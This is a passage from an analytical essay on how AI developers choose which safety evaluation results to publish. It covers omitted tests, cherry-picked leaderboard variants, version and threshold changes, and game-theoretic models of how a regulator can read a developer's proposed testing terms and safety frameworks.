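| 8 | 64% | 15% |
| 10 | 54% | 0.5% |
| 12 | 51% | under 0.1% |

If a developer runs ten tests and publishes six passes, an overseer who knows the total may not need to see the failures. If the developer was free to publish every pass, it would have published a seventh had there been one, so the other four tests failed. This is unraveling again, but it only works if the overseer knows how many tests were run.

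The overseer usually has to guess how many tests the developer ran. If it thinks the developer is equally likely to have run only six tests or to have run ten and picked six to report, six reported passes raise the probability of safety to 64%. They also raise the probability that the developer picked its results from 50% to 68%, because six passes are easier to find among ten tests than among six. The deployer should decline if, before seeing the reported results, it puts the chance of such picking above about 42%.

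These figures assume the tests are independent. If the ten tests largely repeat one another, hiding four matters less, but six passes are also weaker evidence.

### Five choices that affect a published result

Developers make other choices besides which tests to use. The table lists five choices and, for each, a sign that might make an overseer suspicious and the information that would confirm or rule out the suspicion.

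| What the developer chooses | Possible sign of selection | What it should report |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | A test from the last card, or from competitors' cards, is missing | Every test it ran on the model, including those it left out |
| Attempts | A score appears without the number of tries behind it | The number of runs and variants, and how it combined them |
| Model version | The card gives a product name but no fixed version | The exact version behind each result, and whether customers get that version |
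| Safeguards | The card has refusal rates but no capability scores, or the reverse | Results with and without safeguards on the same risk |
| Thresholds | The limit first appears next to the result, or has changed since the last card | The limit and the date on which the developer fixed it |

Omitting tests is a familiar problem in medicine and psychology. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a team that runs three trials and publishes only the one with a positive result. If there is no real effect and each trial has a 5% chance of a false positive, the team has a 14% chance of getting at least one positive result.

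The developer also decides how to score a test. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how the software around a model affects its measured safety, found that the choice of scoring method could create an apparent effect or reverse it.

Outsiders can rarely check for any of this. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time. Honest differences in method may explain much of that, but nobody can tell without the settings. The collection covers many kinds of benchmark, so it describes reporting in general, not safety tests in particular.

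An audit of model cards found a similar lack of detail about safety. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Of these, 376 had cards with safety fields, but the entries were often general warnings with no test protocol or description of observed failures. More popular models did not have more thorough cards, which suggests that user demand is not correcting the problem. However, the audit measured thoroughness crudely, by counting keywords.

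### Choosing the best attempt

The best-documented case of developers choosing which results to publish concerns capability, not safety. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers to their prompt, and the votes determine each model's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on about two million of these contests and found that some developers tested many unreleased variants and published only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants in the month before it released Llama 4. Google tested 10 between January and March 2025, and academic groups tested none.

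A model's score reflects its true strength plus some noise, because the number of votes is limited. The highest of several variants' scores is probably high partly by luck, so on average it overstates that variant's strength. To show that scores can differ without any difference in quality, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

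LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disagreed in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the margins of error for the two copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. This is true, but a developer that picks its highest score is taking advantage of that noise.

The more important disagreement is about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points from testing 10 variants and about 50 points from testing 20. These figures are inconsistent, since testing more variants should produce a larger gain. LMArena objected that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between variants, and estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

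We can roughly check this using the margins of error for the identical copies, which were about 21 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would on average score about 22 points too high. The error shrinks with more votes, so LMArena's smaller figure is plausible for a model with thousands of them.

LMArena also argued that private testing helps developers find their best model, which is good for users. That is a fair defence of choosing the best variant, but not of using the score that got it chosen as an estimate of its quality. The developer can avoid the bias by scoring the chosen variant again on new data. LMArena proposed something similar. If a developer tested more than 10 variants in parallel, the released model's score would be "provisional" until the model received another 2,000 votes.

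When a developer keeps the number of variants it tested secret, an overseer can ask how many it would take to make the published result unconvincing. Psychologists have long asked the same question about unpublished failed studies. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) applies the idea to the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the top model led its rival by 2.61 standard errors. If the two models were equally good, a single variant would get a lead that large about 0.45% of the time. With k variants the chance is at most k times as high, and this upper limit reaches 5% at about 11 variants. The lead is therefore still good evidence if the developer tried 11 variants, but not if it tried 27, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena, a different leaderboard.

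That calculation makes no assumption about how similar the variants are. Similar variants tend to make the same mistakes, so testing them produces fewer lucky scores than testing the same number of independent ones. In Yang and Chen's illustrations, 27 variants are equivalent to 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on their similarity, which outsiders cannot observe. Neither the number of variants nor their similarity mattered for most leads on the leaderboard, because 391 of the 394 leads between neighbouring models were too small to be convincing even if the developer had tested only one variant.

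A developer may benefit from making too few attempts in safety testing. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 5% of the time. A tester who tries once will probably see a refusal, while an attacker who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. A low attack success rate is reassuring only if the developer also reports how many attempts the testers made and how hard they tried.

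### The version and its safeguards

A developer may publish results for one version of a model and sell another. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, checked nine developers that offer their models through an online programming interface. Seven published numerical safety results. Only Anthropic named the exact version it had tested, and none gave outsiders a way to confirm that they were using the tested version. OpenAI, for example, reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" in its GPT-5 system card. Customers can call dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but OpenAI does not say in the card which dated version it tested. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in 19 months.

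Replicate, a company that hosts models, already labels each one with a fingerprint computed from its contents, so a tester can later confirm that the model hasn't changed. Outsiders could also rerun the tests, but Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers have terms of service that forbid or may discourage this.

Choosing which version's score to publish can also make a model look more dangerous. For some dangerous capabilities, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 reports the highest score from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. That score may not describe the released model, but it is cautious, so an overseer has less reason to discount it than a score chosen to make the model look safer.

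Any report should list results with and without safeguards separately, because an attacker may get around the safeguards or steal the model. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR AI, a safety research organisation, reviewed what six developers had published. They found that only OpenAI, in its system card for o1, compared the two sets of results in detail. Anthropic reported dangerous capabilities using a version that seldom refused, but gave no results for the finished product. Google did the opposite for Gemini 1.5. Meta said only that it had not detected a meaningful increase in what malicious users could do with Llama 3.1, and did not say which version it had tested. Alibaba published a brief test of refusals, and DeepSeek published no safety tests. Some of these practices have changed since.

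The team then tested four models from 2024 to show why one kind of result is not enough. They measured knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry, and the models were willing to answer them. To measure refusals, they turned the questions into open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45%. GPT-4o complied with half of the unsafe requests, and the other three models complied with 10–15%.

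An overseer would group o1 with Claude and Gemini after seeing only the refusals, but with GPT-4o after seeing only the knowledge scores. An overseer who saw both would conclude that o1 depended heavily on its safeguards, so OpenAI needed to protect the model from theft and from attempts to retrain it. Because the test used only 39 requests and versions without safeguards were unavailable, it is more useful for illustrating the method than for ranking the models.

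A developer's choice of which result to publish is evidence about its model. A developer would rather publish refusal rates if its model is dangerous but refuses well, and capability results if its model is harmless but refuses badly. An overseer who sees only refusal rates should therefore suspect that the model is capable of harm. That suspicion would have been mistaken for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored lowest of the four models on hazardous knowledge, so the overseer should ask for the capability results rather than rely on the inference.

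A developer can reasonably argue that one good result is enough for a single release, because if a model cannot do serious harm even without safeguards, it hardly matters whether they work. But Bowen and colleagues argue that the next model may be more capable, and that testing refusals on a harmless model takes little effort and helps show whether the safeguards will hold when they are needed.

### Moving the threshold

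A score means little without a stated limit on how high it can acceptably be. Bowen and colleagues show that, on their chemistry questions, o1 and GPT-4o exceed a limit of 60%, but all four models are acceptable if the limit is 80%. A developer can therefore make any score pass by setting the limit after seeing the results.

Developers revise their limits, often without making the changes clear. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of safety frameworks to see whether developers' own summaries would let a reader find each important change. The summaries did not clearly identify 252 of the 392 changes (64%), and for 30% they gave no hint of the change. For example, one version of Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for AI that substantially sped up research, giving twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The next version referred only to "historical rates", with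 no number, while the announcement said the company had "sharpened" its capability levels.

Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated something. The share falls to just under half if we also count new commitments. Summaries failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. The overall failure rate of 64% is less certain than the difference between those two rates. Language models checked the coding, with no second human coder, and they often disagreed about whether a summary had announced a change fully or only in part.

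A developer can show every change by publishing a marked-up copy of the old text. Zhu found that Anthropic had done so for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest. A marked-up copy does not show whether the developer already knew its test results when it moved a limit, so readers also need the dates of the change and the results.

### Results that never exist

A developer can also avoid producing a bad result in the first place. Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, group the ways firms manage evidence of risk into four practices, drawing on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries:

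- influencing what research takes place and how (information generation);
- controlling who sees the results, inside and outside the firm (visibility);
- shaping how people interpret the evidence and how far they trust it (perceived credibility);
- avoiding or limiting any recognition of the risk (acknowledgment).

Selective disclosure mainly involves running studies and publishing only some of the results. A complete list of runs would expose this, but it would not show which studies managers turned down or stop a firm from attacking outside research.

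Tobacco companies show how long such practices can last. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recounts that litigation eventually made the companies' information public, but only after devastating harm to public health. The four largest companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general in 1998. The report concludes that AI developers should open their internal risk research to policymakers and outside experts, but warns that transparency alone is insufficient because companies can distort public understanding of the available evidence. Litigation may be an even slower remedy for AI, because a developer can replace a model within months and a court case could end long after customers had stopped using it.

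### Registering tests, counting runs and standard cards

Medical researchers register trials before running them. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) notes that registries arose partly to stop null results from disappearing. An AI developer that registers its tests, as suggested above for dealing with silence, should also list the model version, the number of attempts, the scoring method and the thresholds. In the example, the overseer could then see from the register that there were ten tests.

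AI developers and researchers have hardly tried registration, which *Safety Under Scaffolding* describes as "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. Incomplete reporting also occurs outside companies. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) checked ten alignment papers and found that only one met its standard for complete reporting, though the sample was very small and only one person coded the papers.

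A developer could undermine registration by running ten tests privately and then registering only the six that its model passed. If the results of each run were independent, the private run would not help, and six passes on the second run would still justify a probability of 86%. If the model always passed the same tests, registration would only repeat the earlier selection, and the probability would be 54%. Tests with many questions give stable scores, so the second case is probably closer to the truth. Registration therefore works best when the developer has to register before the model is ready to test, or when someone else adds tests that the developer has not seen.

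Planning an evaluation in advance also shows what it can prove. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that a developer should work out what it may claim before it runs the evaluation. The paper compares current AI testing with early drug approvals, which treated small trials without side effects as evidence of safety. A model that fails 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 independent attempts without a failure. A developer that registers a plan for 100 attempts therefore knows from the start that even a perfect result cannot support a claimed failure rate of one in a thousand.

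Reporting a count of all runs is less work than registering each one, and the first table shows how much a count can change the conclusion. But the developer decides what qualifies as a run. It could stop a test that was going badly and call it debugging, or merge several tests into one. Yang and Chen add that a count is not enough if the developer kept adjusting its model in response to the scores, because their calculation assumes the set of variants was fixed beforehand. They recommend that leaderboards ask for a record of how the developer chose its variants as well as the count.

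A full count of tests may not be practical, since a developer may test a model constantly while training it. It would be better to separate development testing from release testing. The developer could test as much as it liked during development, then name one final version, run a registered list of tests on it and publish every result. If those tests were new to the model, the number of earlier tests would matter much less, for the same reason that fresh votes correct a leaderboard score.

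Evaluation cards are standard records of how someone ran a test and what it measured. They address cases where a developer publishes a result but leaves out details. *EvalCards* (2025) proposed one such format after reviewing the literature on poor reporting. Reuel and colleagues built a public tool that fills in cards from existing databases, so developers don't have to complete another form. The tool flags missing settings and shows whether the developer or an outsider produced the score. Where both reported the same result, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the settings needed to repeat it, and developers supplied none.

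The tool draws on published material, so it cannot list unpublished tests. Reuel and colleagues leave it to registration systems to record commitments made before a test. An overseer needs both, because a register can show that a result is missing and a card can show that a published result is too vague to use.

### Whether full reporting gives too much away

Developers have good reason to worry about full reporting, because published tests lose their value once developers train for them, and some results could help people who want to cause harm.

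Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, analyse the first problem as a game between an evaluator and a developer. If the evaluator announces a fixed set of tasks, the developer concentrates on those and neglects everything else. If the evaluator picks tasks at random and keeps them private, the developer does better by improving across the board. But each round of testing reveals some tasks. In one version of their model, the evaluator's possible loss from this has an upper limit that grows in proportion to

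n / (n + F)

where n is the number of task observations the developer has had so far and F is the number of possible tasks. With 1,000 possible tasks and 20 revealed in each round, the limit reaches a sixth of its maximum after 10 rounds and half after 50. Truong and colleagues conclude that evaluators have to keep adding new kinds of task, because drawing repeatedly from the same pool only delays the problem.

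This is a strong argument against publishing test questions, but nothing in the table of five choices requires a developer to publish them. The developer can publish the number of tests, the version, the number of attempts and the scores without the questions. If even a test's name is sensitive, the developer can register the test under a code, with a digital fingerprint of the file like the ones Replicate uses for models. An authorised reader could later confirm that the developer had not swapped the test for an easier one.

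A precise score on a weapons test could show a malicious user which model to choose. Bowen and colleagues suggest that in such cases a developer should say publicly only whether the model crossed a threshold, and give the full results to a government body in confidence. Public readers then can't tell a model just below the threshold from one far below it. The developer also has more to gain from moving the threshold, so this kind of reporting is much less useful unless the developer commits to a threshold before testing. For safeguards, the developer could publish how many attacks were tried and how many succeeded, and keep the methods private at least until it has fixed the weakness.

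## How to read the testing terms a developer proposes

When a developer proposes how it will test a model, an overseer can't check for missing results yet, but can ask why this developer chose these terms.

### Why different types may propose the same terms

The testing terms a developer prefers may reveal what it knows. Overseers can take advantage of this problem, known as Myerson's dilemma. *Informed Information Design* (Koessler and Skreta, 2022) points out that customers may change their view of a product when the seller picks a test that is unlikely to find faults or leaves some features untested.

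Under Myerson's inscrutability principle, economists can assume that all types of proposer offer the same terms without ruling out any outcome. Suppose that developers with sound models would offer to test them on week-long tasks, while the rest would offer only hour-long ones. Both groups could instead propose the same plan, which requires the hour-long tests and lets the developer add the week-long ones. The overseer learns nothing when the developer signs this plan, but when the developer decides whether to add the longer tests, the overseer learns exactly as much as it would have from two different proposals.

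The principle simplifies the mathematics because there is only one proposal to analyse. It also helps an overseer read a plan. If every type of developer would have signed the plan, the signature doesn't show which type this developer is, and the overseer can learn the developer's private information only from the test results and the choices the plan leaves open. The overseer should find those choices and make sure it will see how the developer makes them. In the example, it needs to know if the developer decides against week-long tests.

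### Private values and common values

Some of a developer's secrets matter much less to an overseer than others. *The Principal-Agent Relationship with an Informed Principal* (Maskin and Tirole, 1990) studies private values, where the principal's information does not directly affect the other party's payoff. A developer's need for quick revenue roughly fits this case. Once a deployer has agreed to a testing schedule, the deployer gets the same protection whether or not the developer is short of money.

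Maskin and Tirole found that, with private values, the principal (here, the developer) generally does better than if the other party knew her information. The deployer can't tell a hurried developer from a patient one, so it accepts terms that are good enough on average. A hurried developer can then offer slightly less testing than the deployer would otherwise insist on, while a patient one offers slightly more, and both may prefer this to meeting the minimum exactly. The deployer still gets its minimum on average, so it has little reason to fear what the developer keeps private.

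Safety, by contrast, is a common value, because it directly affects the overseer's payoff. Koessler and Skreta put their model of test design in this class for the same reason. Some facts can be either kind. A shortage of money is a private value if the schedule covers everything that matters, but a common value if it leads the developer to do worse work on something that nobody tests. To tell which kind a fact is, an overseer can ask whether knowing it would change its decision.

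For common values, Maskin and Tirole start from terms that the other party would accept whatever it believed. For example, a developer might offer to take no payment until a conclusive test shows that its model is safe. A deployer would agree to this even if it thought the model was almost certainly unsafe. They show that the equilibria are the outcomes in which every type of principal does at least as well as it could under such terms.

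This gives each type a minimum but leaves open how much more it gets. Nishimura (2021), in *Informed Principal Problems in Bilateral Trading*, explains that other outcomes are often better for the principal, and that there is then a continuum of equilibria. Economists' rules for choosing among them give different answers. The intuitive criterion discards an equilibrium if some type could gain by switching to a proposal that the other types would lose by copying. In Nishimura's trading model, only the principal's worst equilibrium survives this test. Myerson's concepts select equilibria that no other achievable outcome improves on for the principal. Nishimura leaves open which argument is more convincing. Dosis (2016), in *On the Informed Principal Model with Common Values*, gets results that differ significantly from Maskin and Tirole's, so an overseer should treat Maskin and Tirole's results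 as a rough guide.

### A release decision with three outcomes

Koessler and Skreta illustrate the problem with a prosecutor who already knows whether a defendant is guilty and designs an investigation to persuade a judge. The example below adapts theirs to AI, using their numbers. The prosecutor becomes a developer, the judge becomes a regulator, and a guilty defendant becomes a safe model.

The prior probability that the model is safe is 1/6. The regulator refuses release if it puts the probability of safety below 1/3, allows a limited release from 1/3 up to 2/3, and allows a full release at 2/3 or above. A refusal is worth 0 to the developer, a limited release 2, and a full release 3, whether or not the model is safe.

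The developer proposes a test and has to report the result truthfully. A safe model always passes, and an unsafe one passes with a probability g that depends on the design of the test. After a pass, Bayes' rule gives

P(safe) = (1/6) / (1/6 + 5g/6) = 1 / (1 + 5g)

This equals 1/3 when g is 0.4 and 2/3 when g is 0.1. The developer therefore has two natural ways to design an imperfect test. The test can let through as many unsafe models as a limited release allows, or as many as a full release allows.

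| Plan | Unsafe models that pass | Decision after a pass | Payoff if the model is safe | Payoff if it is unsafe | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | – (release refused) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lenient test (best ex ante) | 40% | Limited release | 2 | 0.8 | 1.00 |
| Strict test (partial disclosure) | 10% | Full release | 3 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Perfect test (full disclosure) | 0% | Full release | 3 | 0 | 0.50 |

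A developer that has to commit to a test before it knows whether its model is safe cares about the average payoff. It chooses the lenient test, which gives it an average of 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 0.8 = 1.

A developer that already knows its model is safe chooses the test that is best for a safe model. The lenient test gets it only a limited release, because the regulator knows that many unsafe models pass too. The perfect test gets it a full release, which raises its payoff from 2 to 3. Once safe developers switch to the perfect test, anyone who still proposes the lenient one must have an unsafe model, so the regulator refuses release. A developer with an unsafe model would prefer that everyone kept using the lenient test, but it can't stop safe developers from switching. The best it can hope for is that they choose the strict test, which it can also propose and will pass one time in ten.

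A developer can prefer the perfect test without being certain that its model is safe. Suppose it thinks the model is safe with probability c. It expects 2c + 0.8(1 − c) from the lenient test and 3c from the perfect one. The perfect test is better when c is above 4/9, so even a developer that is only 45% confident in its model would prefer it.

The result depends on the regulator being able to offer something better than a limited release. If it could only refuse or allow a limited release, a safe developer would get 2 from the lenient test and could not do better with any other. Koessler and Skreta show that the ex ante plan still holds in this version. If the same is true for AI, safe developers have a reason to propose harder tests when the regulator can grant several levels of approval, but not when it can only say yes or no.

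### Why early commitment may not help the regulator

In the example, a regulator would be mistaken to want developers to commit to a testing plan before they know anything about their models, even though a plan made that early cannot reflect what they know.

The regulator's own payoffs matter here, and Koessler and Skreta do not specify the judge's. Suppose that a limited release gains the regulator 2 if the model is safe and costs it 1 if it is not, that a full release gains or costs it 3, and that a refusal is worth 0. These payoffs produce the cut-offs of 1/3 and 2/3. The regulator then expects:

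- from the lenient test, 1/2 × (1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 1) = 0, because half of all models pass and only a third of those are safe;
- from the strict test, 1/4 × (2/3 × 3 − 1/3 × 3) = 0.25;
- from the perfect test, 1/6 × 3 = 0.5.

The lenient test leaves the regulator no better off than refusing every model without testing. The developer chose the value of g that makes the regulator just willing to allow a release, so the harm from the unsafe models that pass cancels out the benefit from the safe ones. Any payoffs that produce the same cut-offs give the same ranking of the three tests. The regulator is better off when the developer chooses its test after learning whether its model is safe, because a developer with a safe model then insists on a harder test.

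Complete reporting does not solve this problem either. In the original version of the example, from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), the prosecutor starts out uninformed and must by law report the investigation in full. The defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor can design an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and incriminates the innocent three times in seven. The judge, reasoning correctly, then convicts 60% of defendants although only 30% are guilty.

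*How Informed Do You Want Your Principal to Be?*, a study of sales, similarly finds that buyers usually benefit from some restrictions on what a seller knows, but that a ban on using any private information could make them worse off.

Registering tests in advance still prevents a developer from hiding the ones it fails. But early commitment helps the regulator when the regulator designs the test and can hurt it when the developer does, so a regulator that requires registration should also have a say in how hard the tests are. If the regulator could set g before the developer knew its type, it would choose the lowest value available.

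### Which proposals the regulator should expect

The argument that safe developers will abandon the lenient test depends on the regulator responding sensibly to a proposal it did not expect. The standard definition of equilibrium does not require this, because Bayes' rule does not determine what the regulator should believe after an unexpected proposal. The regulator may therefore believe that any developer proposing an unusual test has an unsafe model, so firmly that even a pass would not change its mind. If developers expect this, none of them gains by proposing a new test.

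Koessler and Skreta show that, as a result, every outcome in which the regulator responds correctly to the agreed test is an equilibrium in their example. These outcomes include the lenient test, and even no testing at all, with the regulator refusing every model. A theory that allows all of these predicts very little. In *Neo-Optimum*, Mylovanov and Tröger (2025) make the same complaint about informed-principal problems in general, because pessimistic beliefs can support terms that are worse for every type of principal than some alternative.

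Koessler and Skreta restrict attention to plans that are interim optimal. A plan fails this criterion if there is an alternative, and a belief about which types of developer would propose it, such that every type included in the belief would strictly gain. The lenient test fails because a developer with a safe model would gain from proposing the perfect test, and the regulator can reasonably believe that such a proposal comes from a safe developer. The strict test meets the criterion because it already gives a safe developer the highest possible payoff. Only an unsafe developer could gain from proposing something else, and a regulator that realised this would refuse release.

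The paper proves that an interim optimal plan always exists and that every such plan is an equilibrium. In this example, the interim optimal plans are those in which safe developers get a full release and at most 10% of unsafe models pass. A simple way to check a plan here is to ask whether any type of developer would do better by proving its type. A safe developer gets 3 by doing so, and an unsafe one gets nothing.

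In the theoretical analysis, developers of safe models do equally well whether 10% of unsafe models pass the test or none do, so a regulator can ask for the hardest test in this range without making them worse off. A developer that says its model is safe but objects that a harder test would hurt it needs to point to something the analysis leaves out, such as the cost of the test or the chance that a safe model would fail.

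The simple check doesn't work when a developer wants to be believed only up to a point. Koessler and Skreta add a fourth decision, which the judge takes when almost certain of guilt and which is worth nothing to the prosecutor. In an AI version, a developer might want to show that its model is very good at finding security flaws. Customers pay more as they become more confident of this, but the government bans exports once the probability exceeds 90%. With the other numbers unchanged, the developer would design a test that between 2% and 10% of less capable models also pass, so that a pass always leaves some doubt. When a capability test gives an ambiguous result, an overseer should consider whether the developer could have run a clearer one.

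Mylovanov and Tröger use a different method. They start from a neologism, an unexpected proposal with a believable account of who is making it. The overseer rules out any type that would lose from the proposal and keeps the prior odds between the types that would gain. It may give less weight, or none, to types that would neither gain nor lose. Ideally, no neologism could upset the agreed plan, but in many games every achievable plan can be upset by one. A neo-optimum only has to be at least as good for every type as some benchmark that neologisms cannot upset, or that is arbitrarily close to ones they cannot upset. The benchmark does not have to be achievable.

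Every interim optimal outcome is also a neo-optimum, and in the prosecutor example the two are the same. A neo-optimum also exists in some settings where no interim optimal outcome does, including a version of the classic model of workers who signal their ability to employers. *Neutral Optimum in Private-Values Settings* (Mylovanov and Tröger, 2026) shows that in the private-values case, the solution Myerson proposed in 1983 also meets a strong form of the neologism test.

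All of this works best when the evidence is verifiable. In *Informed communication equilibrium* (2026), Koessler and Skreta study a principal who can only set up a channel for reports that nobody can check. The other players can always ignore those reports, so a principal with good news has much less power to upset a bad equilibrium. A developer that offers a more detailed questionnaire about its own safety practices faces the same problem, but it can avoid this by offering a hard test run by an outsider, provided that the regulator will take the result seriously. A regulator can help by announcing in advance that it will judge an unusually strict test on its results, without treating the offer as suspicious.

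### What a safety framework can reveal

Safety frameworks are the testing terms that developers most often publish. Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best clause from each of its competitors would score 54%.

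The companies' scores for transparency about test results ranged from 0% to 77%. Anthropic scored highest because it promised summaries to the public, government bodies, its staff and its board. OpenAI and Microsoft each scored 64%. Google DeepMind scored 43% because it aimed to inform authorities if a model posed a material risk to public safety but did not promise to publish its results. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression, so all scored 0% on that criterion.

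If every type of developer would adopt a framework, an overseer learns nothing about safety from its adoption. In the release example, the regulator would still think the model was safe with probability 1/6. But the framework can still produce useful evidence later, since every type could sign one that requires them to run the strict test and publish the result. A pass would then raise the probability of safety to 2/3, and a failure would reduce it to zero. So an overseer should give little weight to the signature and look at what the framework would make an unsafe developer do that it would rather avoid.

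Many clauses would not require the developer to do anything. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including a pause in development. xAI, for instance, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". Any type of developer can sign such a clause and decide later, as with the plan with optional week-long tests. The overseer then has to learn from how the developer uses its discretion, which it often can't see. Outsiders may never find out, for example, that a developer considered a pause and decided against it.

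Firm promises are more informative because a reader can see when a developer breaks them. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. Without that promise, the missing card could have meant only that xAI did not normally publish one. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. This also gives developers a reason to promise less, especially if they expect to break a promise.

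Frameworks can differ for reasons other than how much their developers have to hide. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as leading in capabilities. G42, an Emirati company, scored 90% for promising annual external audits, compared with Anthropic's 75% for a narrower review. (SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework.) Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies with less advanced models may face less pressure to act on their promises. A promise to stop at a dangerous level of capability is also easy to make if the company does not expect to reach it. A strict clause may therefore mean that a developer's models are weak, which is somewhat reassuring but is little evidence of how careful the developer is.

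None of the 12 companies promised not to suppress outside findings, so the missing promise does not distinguish one company from another. The theory suggests that a developer confident in its model would gain by being the first to make this promise. Developers may hold back because they fear that outsiders will reveal trade secrets or dangerous details, or because they are not confident about what outsiders will find. They may also have nothing to gain. If the regulator's prior were above 2/3 in the release example, every model would get a full release without a test, and no developer would have a reason to propose one. A safe developer offers more evidence than its competitors only if it would otherwise miss out on something, such as a wider release or a cautious customer.

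### Reading a change of terms

A developer that revises its framework after seeing how its models perform is choosing its terms at the interim stage. Stelling and colleagues describe how xAI's framework changed in 2025. A February draft included specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on cybersecurity tests. The final framework, published in August, omitted the thresholds. xAI also replaced a commitment to external testing of its safeguards with a statement that it "may" give outside teams unredacted versions of its publications.

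xAI's removal of the thresholds should make an overseer somewhat more worried, because a developer whose model was well below a threshold would have had less reason to remove it. It doesn't prove that Grok 4's results led to the change. xAI may have decided that the thresholds were badly chosen, and it never presented the draft as final. The evidence would be weaker if xAI had dropped the thresholds before it tested the model, or had replaced them with different numbers and explained why.

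Google DeepMind's revision in the same year is harder to interpret. It lets the company consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it. Anthropic's framework at the time had a similar clause, under which it might lower its safeguards if a competitor had already released an equally dangerous model without them. Any developer could want such a clause, because even a careful one loses customers to careless competitors. But the clause makes the framework less useful to an overseer, which has to know about other companies' models to work out what this developer has promised.

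Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026, too late to affect its score, and published a long explanation. Any type of developer could write an explanation, so the fact that one exists is weak evidence. The content can be more useful if it includes claims that others can check, such as what competitors are doing or why a safeguard proved impractical. For any revision, an overseer should ask whether the developer would have made the same change if its latest tests had gone better.

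### How far the theory applies to AI developers

No published study appears to have estimated an informed-principal model with data on AI developers. Among the closest work, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates a market in which a regulator chooses each month between measures such as asking for voluntary commitments, requiring safety reports and ordering an audit. In one version, a language model given fixed instructions plays the regulator. Such a simulation can show what might follow from its assumptions, but not how real developers choose their terms. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) also treats regulation as a problem of unequal information, and builds on statistical tests designed for people who respond strategically to them. Kovařík and colleagues argue that researchers still need to apply economists' results on testing and principal-agent problems to AI. They warn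 that any model may leave out something important and mislead people who take it at face value.

The release example assumes that a developer can propose a test that no unsafe model would pass, but nobody has such a test for the most serious AI risks. Suppose the best available test lets through 20% of unsafe models. A pass then raises the probability of safety from 1/6 to only 1/2, which is not enough for a full release. A safe developer gets a payoff of 2 from this test, the same as from the lenient one, so it has no reason to insist on the stricter test unless the regulator also treats the proposal itself as a good sign. The pressure on developers to abandon lenient plans therefore depends on how good the tests are. Better tests would give overseers more reliable results and give safe developers a reason to propose them.

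Researchers could look for this behaviour in the record of framework revisions. If the theory is right, developers should be more likely to weaken a threshold shortly after a model has come close to it, and to tighten one after good results. Published frameworks and system cards give some of the dates, but not when each developer first saw its results. An overseer could obtain those dates by asking developers to date and keep their internal test reports.

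## What a safe developer can do to be believed

When no test can settle whether a model is safe, a developer with a safe model has trouble standing out, because an unsafe developer can make all the same claims. The safe developer can still do something that an unsafe one would lose too much by copying. Economists call this costly signaling, and the standard model of it comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973).

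### Spence's model

*Spence's Job Market Signaling Model*, a set of lecture slides, presents a version of Spence's model of education in which some workers produce twice as much as others and employers can't tell them apart. Schooling costs the more productive workers half as much as it costs the others, and Spence assumed that it makes nobody more productive. Employers can still pay more to people with enough schooling, because only the more productive workers find it worth getting.

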